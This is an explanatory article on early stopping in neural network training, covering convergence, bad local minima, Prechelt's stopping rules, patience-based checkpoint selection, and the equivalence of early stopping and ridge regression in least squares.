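# Early stopping in neural network training and what a stopped run can show about bad minima

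## What convergence, local minima and early stopping mean

Early stopping means ending a neural network's training before its training loss has converged. In the classic form, engineers measure the network's error on data held out of training and stop when that error no longer improves. On large runs, the computing budget often determines when training stops instead. Researchers have long asked whether training can settle into a poor solution when the same network could have reached a much better one. Runs stopped early for either reason leave a gap in the evidence on this question, because they may not have settled into any solution yet.

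### How training moves the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the known answers on a set of N examples. A loss function ℓ puts a number on the mismatch for a single example, and the training loss is the average of those numbers:

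L(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ(w, x₁) + ℓ(w, x₂) + … + ℓ(w, x_N)]

Here w stands for all the weights together. We can picture L as a landscape in which w is a position and the loss is the height of the ground.

The gradient of L collects the slopes of this landscape, one for each weight, and points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the opposite way. Since computing the gradient over all N examples for every step costs too much on large data sets, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch:

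w_new = w − η · g_B(w)

g_B(w) is the average gradient over the examples in batch B, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step and which engineers usually lower during training. The average of g_B(w) over all possible batches equals the true gradient, but the gradient from any single batch differs from it by a random amount, called the gradient noise.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. For example, in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) trained a network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs. With 128 examples per batch, this took roughly 80,000 steps.

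A network can have a low training loss and still do badly on new inputs. With enough weights, it can even fit every training example exactly, including the noise, which is called interpolation. Practitioners therefore divide their data into three sets. They run SGD only on the training set. They periodically measure the error on the validation set and use it to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop. They don't use the test set until all those choices are final, because a network chosen for its score on one set of data will tend to do better on that set than on new data.

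The classic stopping rule depends on validation error, while the minima in the old question are minima of the training loss. Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference.

### Critical points, good and bad

The training loss of a network with a single weight can be drawn as a curve. In one example, the curve drops from the left into a shallow valley, climbs over a hump, comes down to a short level ledge and then drops again into a deep valley. The critical points are the places where the slope is zero, which here are the two valley floors, the top of the hump and the ledge. The valley floors are local minima because no small change to the weight lowers the loss from there. The shallow one is also a bad minimum, a local minimum whose training loss is well above the lowest the same network could reach, though how far counts as "well above" is a matter of judgment. The ledge is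 the closest one-dimensional equivalent of a saddle point, a critical point from which some directions lead down and others up, as at a mountain pass when there are two weights.

On a curve, the second derivative is positive at the floor of an ordinary valley and negative at the top of a hump. For a loss that depends on many weights, the counterpart is the Hessian, the matrix of all the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative. If some are zero and none are negative, the eigenvalues don't show whether the point is a minimum, as on the ledge. This is a problem in practice because most eigenvalues in trained networks lie near zero and only a few are large, as *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena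 and colleagues, 2021) recounts from earlier measurements.

Bad minima are easy to produce on a small scale. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Deep Networks*, give an example for a network with one hidden unit, which computes v · max(0, wx + b) + c for input x. The data are five points (x, y): (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). With w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the network fits the first three points exactly. The hidden unit is off at the other two inputs, so the network outputs c for both. Their targets are −3 and 3, so the best constant output for them is 0, the current value of c. The squared errors sum to 18, and no small change to w, b, v and c reduces that sum. Changing w to −7 and b to −4 reduces it to 14, but the weights would have to pass through settings with a higher loss to get there in small steps.

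The example also shows why zero eigenvalues are common. Doubling w and b while halving v leaves the output unchanged, so this minimum is a curve of equivalent settings and the loss is flat along it.

"Bad" here refers only to training loss, but some researchers use the word differently. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) uses it for minima that fit the training data perfectly but perform poorly on test data. In its experiments, SGD reached such minima when networks were first trained on random labels and then on the true ones. These minima are not bad as defined above, because no network could fit the training data better.

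Conversely, a network can be stuck well short of interpolation and have little left to learn that would help with new data. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a network trained on 8,000 noisy examples got stuck at a training loss of about 0.082, and further training with a falling learning rate only lowered it to just above 0.0815. The paper attributes this to a spurious stationary point, a critical point that is not a global minimum of the loss. The noise level in the data was 0.09, roughly the loss of a predictor that knew the true rule.

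### Three things people call convergence

Someone who says a run has converged may mean that the loss curve has gone flat, that the gradient is close to zero, or that the weights have stopped moving. All three happen together on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss surface with exact gradients and a small enough learning rate. In real network training, some of these often happen without the others.

Gradient noise alone can keep the weights moving after the training loss has levelled off. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is w² + 1, which has its minimum at w = 0. The full gradient is zero there, but the gradients from the individual examples are −2 and 2. If SGD with one example per batch and a learning rate of 0.1 reaches w = 0, its next step therefore moves w by 0.2. The weight keeps moving, and the training loss, once smoothed, levels off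 at about 1.11 instead of 1.

Full-scale networks behave similarly. Kunin and colleagues took five standard image networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained them for ten more epochs. Performance had converged, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and their distance from the starting point kept growing. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) treats such endless oscillation as common enough that theories of generalization should stop assuming that training reaches a fixed point.

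An older experiment, reported in *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016), trained networks with 819,557 weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All of the networks reached zero error by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving for another hundred epochs. Lipton concluded that the weights were crossing flat regions and had not arrived at critical points. The movement doesn't establish this, because every point in a perfectly flat region is a critical point, and noise would also keep the weights moving around a true minimum.

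Gradient descent can fail to settle at a minimum even without noise. On a parabola (a/2)w², a step of exact gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηa). If ηa is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands higher on the other side. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, except by landing on it exactly. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) studies networks in this regime, where the training loss still falls over the long run, though not at every step.

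The weights can also stop because of the learning rate, regardless of the landscape. Every step is proportional to the learning rate, so a schedule that reduces it to zero stops the weights wherever they are. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, shows a language model with 120 million weights whose gradient norm (the length of the gradient) more than doubled towards the end of such a schedule. He traces the rise to an interaction between the schedule, the normalization layers that rescale signals inside the network, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The doubling means that a run can stop without a small gradient ever appearing in its logs. It doesn't prove that the model was far from a minimum, because noise dominates the batch gradients on data of this kind.

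Tran and colleagues estimated the full gradient, without the batch noise, from very large batches or from all the training data. On CIFAR-10 the gradient shrank during training, as the textbook picture predicts. On GPT-2, an early language model, it hardly shrank, and on ImageNet it grew, although the optimizers were still making steady progress in both cases.

A small gradient does not guarantee that a minimum is nearby. The simplest example is a single weight with the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), which is common in classification. The slope approaches zero as w increases, but the loss has no minimum, so w keeps growing forever. Even when a critical point is nearby, the small gradient does not show which kind it is. Kakade, in *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more*, tells students that it is computationally difficult to determine whether a point with a small gradient is near a saddle,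 a local minimum or a global minimum. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) notes that gradient descent slows down near all of them. A loss curve that flattens late in training may therefore be on a plateau, a long stretch with hardly any change before the loss falls again. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) proposed the name "effective local minima" for places where training has visibly stalled, because it is hard to verify that a real minimum is there.

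### Two runs with the same record

Suppose an engineer trains the same network twice from different random starting weights and stops both runs at epoch 30, when each has a validation error of 8 percent and a training loss of 0.30. If training had continued, run A's training loss would have fallen to 0.01, while run B's would have levelled off at 0.25 in a bad minimum. Yet the loss curves, validation errors and any gradient norms the engineer recorded could be identical for both runs.

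On the one-weight curve, for example, a point on the way down to the shallow valley can have the same loss, gradient and curvature as a point on the way down to the deep one. All three describe the curve at the current point, whereas the depth of the valley depends on a part of the curve that the run has not yet reached.

A network can appear stuck in a local minimum while it is still moving. Breuel (2015), in *On the Convergence of SGD Training of Neural Networks*, trained many small networks on MNIST and mapped how their predictions changed over time. The map appeared to show each network stuck in its own local minimum, but when he followed a few of the paths separately, all of them were still moving slowly towards a common region. Two networks that he trained for 500 epochs had very similar error rates but were still far apart, and neither had reached a minimum.

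The outcome can also depend on what the engineer does next. *An Alternative View* (2018) trained a network for 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, and the run did not settle. It then continued training from several epochs of that run, each time for another 150 epochs at a lower learning rate. The branches ended in what it identifies as different local minima, and those from later epochs had lower training loss. The question of which minimum a stopped run "was heading for" therefore has an answer only for a particular way of continuing it. Continuing the run could provide that answer, but SGD converges so slowly on large problems that this is rarely practical.

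There are three main views on how much this gap in the evidence matters. The first is that it hardly matters, because the training minimum was never the goal. Early stopping checks predictions on held-out data, "which is what we care about", as Murray (2018) writes in notes for an Edinburgh course. The second is that longer runs would seldom have ended in a bad minimum, at least in large networks, although Grosse and Ba concede in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8* that it is "poorly understood" why the bad minima one can construct do not arise in practice. The third is that bad minima exist for networks and data sets of finite size, and that a run stopped early can end before anyone could see one. Świrszcz and colleagues construct some of these minima.

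## How training runs are stopped in practice

### The first validation rules

Around 1990, researchers began using held-out data to decide when to end training. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) credit the idea to Morgan and Bourlard's 1989 paper *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*.

Morgan and Bourlard trained networks on 64 noisy examples to sort points into 16 classes, and tested them on a second noisy copy of the same points. In one version of the task, their largest network classified 47.2 percent of the training examples and 40.5 percent of the test examples correctly after 5,000 passes through the data. After 10,000 passes, training accuracy had risen to 91.1 percent and test accuracy had dropped to 28.1 percent. Stopping after 5,000 passes, when test accuracy was higher, would have left more than half of the training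 examples misclassified while training accuracy was still rising rapidly.

They had already met the problem in their speech recognition work, with 26,767 training examples. They checked the network on held-out speech after every pass, lowered the learning rate when its score fell, and stopped training when the score no longer improved. With this procedure, a network with 200 hidden units scored only 3.1 percentage points below one with 20. They concluded that monitoring held-out data made the choice of network size much less critical.

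*Predicting the Future* (Weigend, Huberman and Rumelhart, 1990) also used validation to guard against overfitting, for example when forecasting sunspots. A companion paper on exchange rates, *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* (Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman), used held-out error to choose a target for the training error. The network reached the target at around epoch 230. From then on, a growing penalty removed weights while the training error stayed roughly level. The researchers had chosen that level, but someone who saw only the training curve might have taken it for convergence.

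### Prechelt's criteria

The simplest validation rule ends training the first time the validation error rises. Real validation curves go up and down too often for this to work well. In the 1990s, most researchers picked a more tolerant rule ad hoc or stopped their runs by hand. In *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, Prechelt (1998) compared 14 rules from three families. Under all of them, the engineer keeps a copy of the weights with the lowest validation error so far and uses that copy once the run ends.

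The first family uses the generalization loss, the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest one so far. If E_va(t) is the validation error after epoch t and E_opt(t) is the lowest up to that epoch, then:

GL(t) = 100 · (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1)

The rule GL_α ends the run as soon as GL(t) exceeds α. For example, if the lowest error so far is 0.200 and the current error is 0.206, the generalization loss GL(t) is 3, so GL₂ ends the run but GL₅ does not.

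Prechelt assumed that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse while the training error is still falling fast. The second family therefore also measures training progress over a strip of k epochs, where E_tr is the training error:

P_k(t) = 1000 · (average E_tr in the strip / lowest E_tr in the strip − 1)

PQ_α ends the run when the generalization loss GL(t) divided by the training progress P_k(t) exceeds α. Prechelt measured progress over strips of five epochs. Suppose the generalization loss is 3 and the training error falls from 0.110 to 0.102 in equal steps over a strip. Progress is then about 39 and the quotient is about 0.08, so none of his PQ rules would end the run. If the training error had barely moved and progress were 0.8, the quotient would be 3.75, and all of them would end it.

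The third family disregards the size of the changes. UP_s ends the run when the validation error has risen in s successive strips.

Since none of these rules is certain to end a run, Prechelt also stopped training after 3,000 epochs or when progress fell below 0.1, which means that the average training error in a strip was less than 0.01 percent above the lowest in that strip. The progress rule uses only the training error, so it would end a run on a long plateau as well as in a minimum.

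He trained 1,296 small networks on 12 tasks with between 214 and 7,200 examples each, and recorded when each of the 14 rules would have ended each run. The table shows six of the rules, with training time and test error relative to GL₂. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rule matched the lowest validation error found by any of the 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
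|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP₈ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Training takes about four times as long under PQ₃ as under UP₂, and test error is roughly 4 percent lower. On average, runs under PQ₃ lasted about three times as long as it took to reach the weights that Prechelt kept, so much of the extra time brought no benefit. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a chapter on the same experiments, recommends a fast stopping rule unless a gain of this size is worth the extra training time. His networks were tiny by current standards. He also trained them with RPROP, which uses the whole training set for every step, so the results do not include the effects of SGD's gradient noise.

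One of his validation curves, from a network with two hidden layers of four units each trained on the Glass dataset, shows why the choice is difficult. The validation error went through 16 local minima, four of them lower than any earlier point, before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the best at epoch 205, where the validation error was 1.1 percent lower. Training until epoch 400 to find the better one would have taken about seven times as long as stopping shortly after epoch 45. Stopping at epoch 205 would have been faster, but nobody could have known then that no lower point would follow.

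These 16 minima are dips in the validation error over time, and the training loss can fall steadily through every one of them.

The stopping point also depends on which examples are in the validation set. Dodier's *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks* demonstrated this with a linear model whose training loss has only one minimum, so bad minima played no part in the result. Dodier fixed the starting weights and the 20 training examples, so that training always followed the same path, and then generated 1,000 validation sets of 20 examples each. With 288 of these sets, the validation error rose from the beginning, so the rule would have stopped training at the starting weights. With 701, it stopped training somewhere along the path, and with the other 11 it never stopped training.

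A larger validation set would reduce the scatter but leave fewer examples for training. Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, avoid this trade-off with a rule that uses only the gradients. In its version for full gradients, the run ends when

(M/D) · [g₁²/s₁ + g₂²/s₂ + … + g_D²/s_D] < 1

Here M is the number of training examples and D the number of weights. For each weight k, g_k is the gradient of the training loss and s_k is the variance of that gradient across examples. Even if the true gradient over all possible data were zero, the squared gradient computed from M examples would typically be about s_k/M by chance. The rule stops training when the squared gradients are, on average, no larger than that. The training loss still has a slope at this point, but the slope may reflect only chance variation in the sample.

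### Patience and the choice of a checkpoint

According to Opperman and colleagues, one of the most common rules today is to stop when the validation error has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. Suppose the patience is 3 and the validation error in the first six epochs is 10.0, 9.2, 9.0, 9.1, 9.0 and 9.3 percent. The lowest value came at epoch 3, and the tie at epoch 5 does not count as an improvement. The run therefore ends after epoch 6, and the engineer keeps the weights from epoch 3 without learning whether more training would have lowered the error further.

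Alternatively, the engineer can save a checkpoint after every epoch of the full planned run, then choose the one with the best validation result. Stopping with patience uses the same criterion but can only choose from the epochs completed before the stop. Finishing the run also gives a complete record of the training loss.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much worse the chosen checkpoint can be when patience ends the run. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 20,000 epochs on each of 26 tabular datasets. They also trained ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. After completing every run, they worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have ended it. They then calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score at any epoch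 of the full run, as a percentage of that best score.

The table shows the 95th percentile of these gaps for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Five percent of the gaps were larger than the figures shown. Macro-F1 is a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

| Data and test score | Validation measure | Full run | Patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
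| Tabular, accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Images, accuracy | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Images, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Macro-F1 was a better guide than cross-entropy to the best macro-F1 checkpoint when the full run was available, but a worse one when patience was used to stop training. It probably did worse with patience because it changes only when the network's predicted class for some example changes, so it can stay level for 20 epochs while the loss is still falling.

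The most extreme result came from image networks trained with C-Loss, a loss designed to be less sensitive to mislabelled examples. With macro-F1 as the validation measure, the 95th percentile of the gap was 3.7 percent for full runs and 97.2 percent for runs stopped by patience. A network with a gap of 97 percent has learned almost nothing, yet the same runs produced far better checkpoints later. An engineer who had only the stopped run might well have concluded that training was stuck.

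These figures describe near-worst cases, and typical gaps were smaller. A patience of 20 is also very short for a run of 20,000 epochs, and Apicella and colleagues did not test a longer patience. No one could have reliably matched the best test score, because finding the epoch where it occurred requires the test set.

Training for a fixed number of epochs also did better than patience in most comparisons in a medical benchmark. In *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict a patient's risk of dying from one cause when another may come first. Using records of 1,936 breast cancer patients, they trained two neural networks, DeSurv and DeepHit, either for 300 epochs or with a patience of 20. The integrated Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted risks, was 0.152 for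 DeSurv after 300 epochs and 0.184 with early stopping. For DeepHit, it was 0.156 after 300 epochs and 0.163 with early stopping.

DeSurv's median scores over the five test splits were much closer than these averages, at 0.152 and 0.156, so one or two bad splits probably account for most of the difference. DeepHit did better with early stopping on one measure of how well it ranked patients by risk (0.669 against 0.626). Its loss includes a similar ranking term, which may explain why stopping on that loss helped. Early stopping also affected which hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and network size) the researchers selected, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of run length.

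### Two errors in one validation loss

In the last row of the table from Apicella and colleagues, the gap is 18.3 percent with or without patience. Cutting the run short made no difference there, because the cross-entropy on validation data pointed to a poor checkpoint even when every epoch was available. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, offer an explanation for this kind of mismatch. They split the validation loss of a classifier into two parts:

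validation loss = calibration error + refinement error

Calibration error measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. A network that assigns a probability of 99 percent to answers that are right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, which adds to its loss. Refinement error measures how poorly the network's outputs distinguish the classes. It is the loss that would remain after replacing each predicted probability with the actual frequency.

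Suppose that at epoch 20 a binary classifier is right 85 percent of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 85 percent. Its cross-entropy is 0.42, all of it refinement error. By epoch 60, it is right 90 percent of the time but always assigns its answer a probability of 99 percent. Its cross-entropy has risen to 0.47, of which 0.33 is refinement error and 0.14 is calibration error. Stopping on validation loss would select epoch 20, even though the network at epoch 60 separates the classes better and recalibrating its probabilities would reduce its loss to 0.33.

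According to Berta and colleagues, a deep network that already separates the training examples well can reduce the training loss further by becoming more confident. It is then overconfident on new examples, though it may still be getting better at distinguishing them. The lowest validation loss can therefore be a compromise between the error in confidence and the error in distinguishing examples, which reach their minima at different epochs.

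One method is to correct the network's probabilities after every epoch and choose the epoch with the lowest corrected validation loss. The correction, temperature scaling, multiplies all the log-probabilities by a single number fitted on the validation set, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This changes the network's confidence but not its ranking of the possible answers. In an example on CIFAR-10, the method selected a later epoch than the ordinary validation loss did. It generally gave a lower test loss on three image datasets and on most of the larger tabular ones, but the results were less clear on small or easy datasets.

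Validation loss can rise merely because the network has become overconfident. A rise is therefore weak evidence that the network has nothing more to learn, and it does not show that the training loss is near a minimum.

### Token budgets and abandoned trials

All these rules work only if the validation measure eventually stops improving. This usually happens when a network sees the same examples many times, but large language models see most of their text only once or a few times during pretraining. The loss on a batch of new text, measured before the model trains on it, is already close to a held-out error. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass are less prone to overfitting. A 1990s analysis by Amari and colleagues, which Prechelt discusses, likewise found that early stopping does not help when there are very many training examples.

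Developers therefore usually decide in advance how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model will train on, based largely on the available computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 · N · T arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights used for each token and T is the number of tokens. Once a developer has fixed the model's size and the number of operations, the rule determines T.

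The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. After a short warm-up, the developers held the learning rate at 0.0002 until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens, then lowered it gradually to 0.00002 over the remaining 5.5 trillion. The model uses about 32 billion weights for each token, so the rule of thumb gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models gives a total of about 36 trillion tokens.

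A falling learning rate makes the weights change more slowly wherever they are, so the loss curve can level off because of the planned decay. A developer with twice the budget would normally begin the decay later, and the loss would level off at a different point.

Engineers also end many runs because other runs are doing better. This often happens when they choose hyperparameters, since they start many trials and abandon the weak ones early. Successive halving, for example, might train 64 networks with different settings for one epoch, keep the best 32 and train those up to epoch 2, then keep the best 16 and train those up to epoch 4, and so on until a single network reaches epoch 64. A good setting that starts slowly can be eliminated, so a variant called Hyperband repeats the search with different numbers of trials and different minimum run lengths. Apicella and colleagues cite work by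 Guan and colleagues showing that the results of such searches also depend on the validation measure.

Networks that make little progress early in training are among the first that the search stops. Some may be on a plateau and others in a bad minimum, but their runs end before anyone can tell which.

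## The view that the training minimum is the wrong target

When an engineer abandons a run early, nobody learns whether it was on a plateau or heading for a bad minimum. On the first of the three views, this matters little. Engineers train networks to predict well on new data, and the training loss is only a stand-in computed from a limited and often noisy sample. The weights that minimize it also fit some of the noise. If a run passes through weights that predict better on new data, the engineer should stop there and need not ask where the run would have ended.

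The case is clearest for linear least squares, because there one can calculate every step of training and its effect on new predictions.

### Least squares, one direction at a time

A linear model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. If the training loss is half the average squared error, it has the shape of a bowl, and the eigenvectors of its Hessian give perpendicular directions that gradient descent treats separately. Take one of these directions, with curvature λ. Let u be the position of the weights along it and u* the position of the minimum. Along this direction the loss is a parabola, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to u* by 1 − ηλ, as in the earlier example of overshooting. If the weights start at zero, the position after t steps is:

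u_t = [1 − (1 − ηλ)^t] · u*

The bracket is the fraction of the path that training has covered. When ηλ is between 0 and 1, this fraction rises steadily towards 1, and faster where the curvature is higher.

Suppose η is 0.5 and there are two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01. Each step halves the remaining distance in the first direction but shortens it by only 0.5 percent in the second. After 20 steps, the weights have covered 99.9999 percent of the distance in the first direction and 9.5 percent in the second. They need about 1,000 steps to cover 99.3 percent in the second.

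Now suppose that the minimum is one unit away in both directions. By step 20, the length of the gradient has fallen from 1 to 0.009, and the loss has fallen by over 99 percent of the possible amount. In the slow direction, 90 percent of the distance remains, although both the loss curve and the gradient would suggest that training was nearly over. The slope in each direction is the curvature times the distance to the minimum, so where the curvature is low, even a long distance produces a small gradient.

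### Why stopping partway can help

In least squares, the curvature in a direction is the average squared size of the training inputs along it. The data determine the weights well in directions where the inputs vary a lot, but in directions where the inputs hardly vary, a little noise in the labels can move the minimum a long way.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give a formula for the resulting error. Suppose the labels come from a true linear rule plus noise of variance σ², there are n examples, and the true rule has position b in a given direction. When training has covered a fraction f of the path, the expected squared error in that direction is:

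(1 − f)² · b² + f² · σ²/(nλ)

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has already fitted. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, σ²/(nλ) is 0.01 in the fast direction of the example and 1 in the slow one. The table shows the error in the slow direction for three possible values of b.

| Step | Slow path covered | Error if b = 0 | Error if b = 1 | Error if b = 3 |
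|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 7.37 |
| 138 | 49.9% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.51 |
| 459 | 90.0% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| At the minimum | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If b is 1, stopping at step 138 gives half the error of running to the minimum. If b is 0, there is nothing to learn in this direction, and every step makes the model worse. But if b is 3, stopping at step 20 leaves an error seven times as large as at the minimum.

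Stopping therefore filters out directions that the data support weakly, whether or not they contain real signal. It works well when most of what is worth learning lies in the well-supported directions. A validation set helps to choose the stopping time, but the same time applies to every direction. If b is 3 in one slow direction and 0 in another, no single stopping time is best for both.

In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) saw the same trade-off when they fitted a curve to 100 noisy observations of a V-shaped function. They used a kernel model, which bases each prediction on how similar the new input is to the training inputs, as measured by a fixed function called the kernel. The prediction error reached its lowest point within about 20 steps, then rose as the model began to fit the noise.

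They also derived a stopping rule that needs no validation set. It ends training just before the sum of the step sizes crosses a threshold that depends on the inputs, the kernel and the noise level. For several classes of kernel, they proved that no method can improve on the rule's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The rule doesn't use the training loss or its gradient, so in this setting one can choose a good stopping time without knowing how close training is to the minimum.

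### The link to ridge regression

Statisticians had another way to stop a linear model from fitting noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and then minimizes the sum:

average squared error + r · (sum of squared weights)

In each direction, the minimum of this sum lies λ/(λ + r) of the way from zero to the unpenalized minimum. Like early stopping, ridge regression shrinks the solution most in directions with low curvature.

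Ali and colleagues match the two methods by setting r to 1/(ηt). In the example, step 20 corresponds to r = 0.1, for which ridge regression covers 91 percent of the fast path and 9.1 percent of the slow one. The methods differ more at step 1,000, which corresponds to r = 0.002, because ridge regression covers only 83 percent of the slow path. For gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge solution. If both methods use their best settings and the true weights have no preferred direction, the average error of the stopped weights is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression.

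They also showed that every point on the path of gradient descent is the exact minimum of some penalized loss, provided that the learning rate is small enough. The strength of the penalty differs by direction:

λ / [(1 − ηλ)^(−t) − 1]

At step 20 of the example, it is about 0.095 in the slow direction and one millionth in the fast one. A stopped run on least squares has therefore reached a minimum of a function other than the training loss.

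Later papers favor different methods. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that gradient descent stopped at the right time is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor and is sometimes far better. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) found a setting where ridge regression with the best penalty can come close to the lowest achievable error but gradient descent with the best stopping time cannot. The two results are compatible because the first allows gradient descent to be worse by a constant factor, which can be enough to keep it from being nearly optimal.

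Wu and colleagues also compared gradient descent with SGD that sees each example once. Neither method is always better, but on some problems they constructed, gradient descent does much worse than SGD even when stopped at the best time. Results about stopping exact gradient descent therefore don't automatically apply to SGD. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the link between early stopping and explicit penalties to a wider family of methods, but its bounds are coarser.

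A classifier's training loss may have no minimum and keep falling as the weights grow. This is usual for linear classifiers with more weights than examples. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this case with noisy labels in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They found that the loss on new data grows without limit as training continues, but if training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples increases.

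The difference also affects how often the classifier is wrong. For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits all the noisy labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by roughly the square root of ln n. Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, such as from 1,000 examples to a trillion. Stopped gradient descent needs far fewer. However, the proof uses the true weights to pick the stopping time, which an engineer would have to estimate from validation data.

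### The gradient at a good stopping point

If the best weights are not at the training minimum, the training gradient there will usually not be zero. Dodier worked out what a validation rule requires instead. Gradient descent moves the weights against the training gradient, so by the chain rule the validation loss changes at the rate:

−(training gradient) · (validation gradient)

The validation loss stops falling when this product reaches zero, which happens when the two gradients are perpendicular, even if neither is small.

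Suppose that in the slow direction of the earlier example, the true minimum is at 1 but noise has moved the training minimum to 2. With unlimited validation data, the validation loss is lowest when the weights reach 1, at about step 138. At that step, the weights are only halfway to the training minimum, and the training gradient is about 0.01 and points along the slow direction.

For linear models, the points where the two gradients are perpendicular usually form an ellipsoid that passes through both the training minimum and the validation minimum. Dodier also found that the most probable stopping point on a given path does not depend on the size of the validation set. It is the point where training would stop with unlimited validation data, and smaller sets only scatter the stops around it. The chain rule also applies to nonlinear networks, but their possible stopping points may form several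 separate surfaces, and Dodier warned that his theory cannot account for local minima.

Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, proved a related result for nonlinear networks. They assume that the true function is itself a small network with one hidden layer of tanh units, that the trained network is at least as large, and that each label is the true output plus Gaussian noise. Consider any weights with which the trained network computes the true function exactly. Its remaining error on each example is then just the noise ξ in that label, so the gradient of the training loss is:

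−(1/n) · [ξ₁ · ∇f(x₁) + ξ₂ · ∇f(x₂) + … + ξ_n · ∇f(x_n)]

Here ∇f(x) contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The simplest weight is the output bias, a constant that the network adds to every output. The output's derivative with respect to this bias is 1 for every example, so the slope of the training loss along it is minus the average noise. Gaussian noise has zero probability of averaging exactly zero, so the weights that match the true function are almost surely not a critical point of the training loss. Gradient descent started there would move away and begin to fit the noise.

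The gradient there need not be large. With 100 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.2, the slope along the bias is typically about 0.02, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. The gradient-based rule of Mahsereci and colleagues also ends a run when the gradient is small enough to be chance variation of this size.

Maleknia and Sato trained a network of two tanh units on 100 examples of a function that a single unit can compute. They ran gradient descent for 2 million steps, once with exact labels and once with label noise of standard deviation 0.2. Both runs crossed a plateau and then moved slowly near the true function. The training error then fell again in the run with exact labels. In the noisy run, the error stayed flat while the weights passed through this region, and the weights eventually moved to a solution that overfitted.

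Maleknia and Sato describe the true weights as attracting when there is no noise and as saddles when there is. But they also prove that the true weights are not critical points in the noisy case, so the weights cannot literally be saddle points. The word "saddle" does describe how the path approaches the region and then leaves it.

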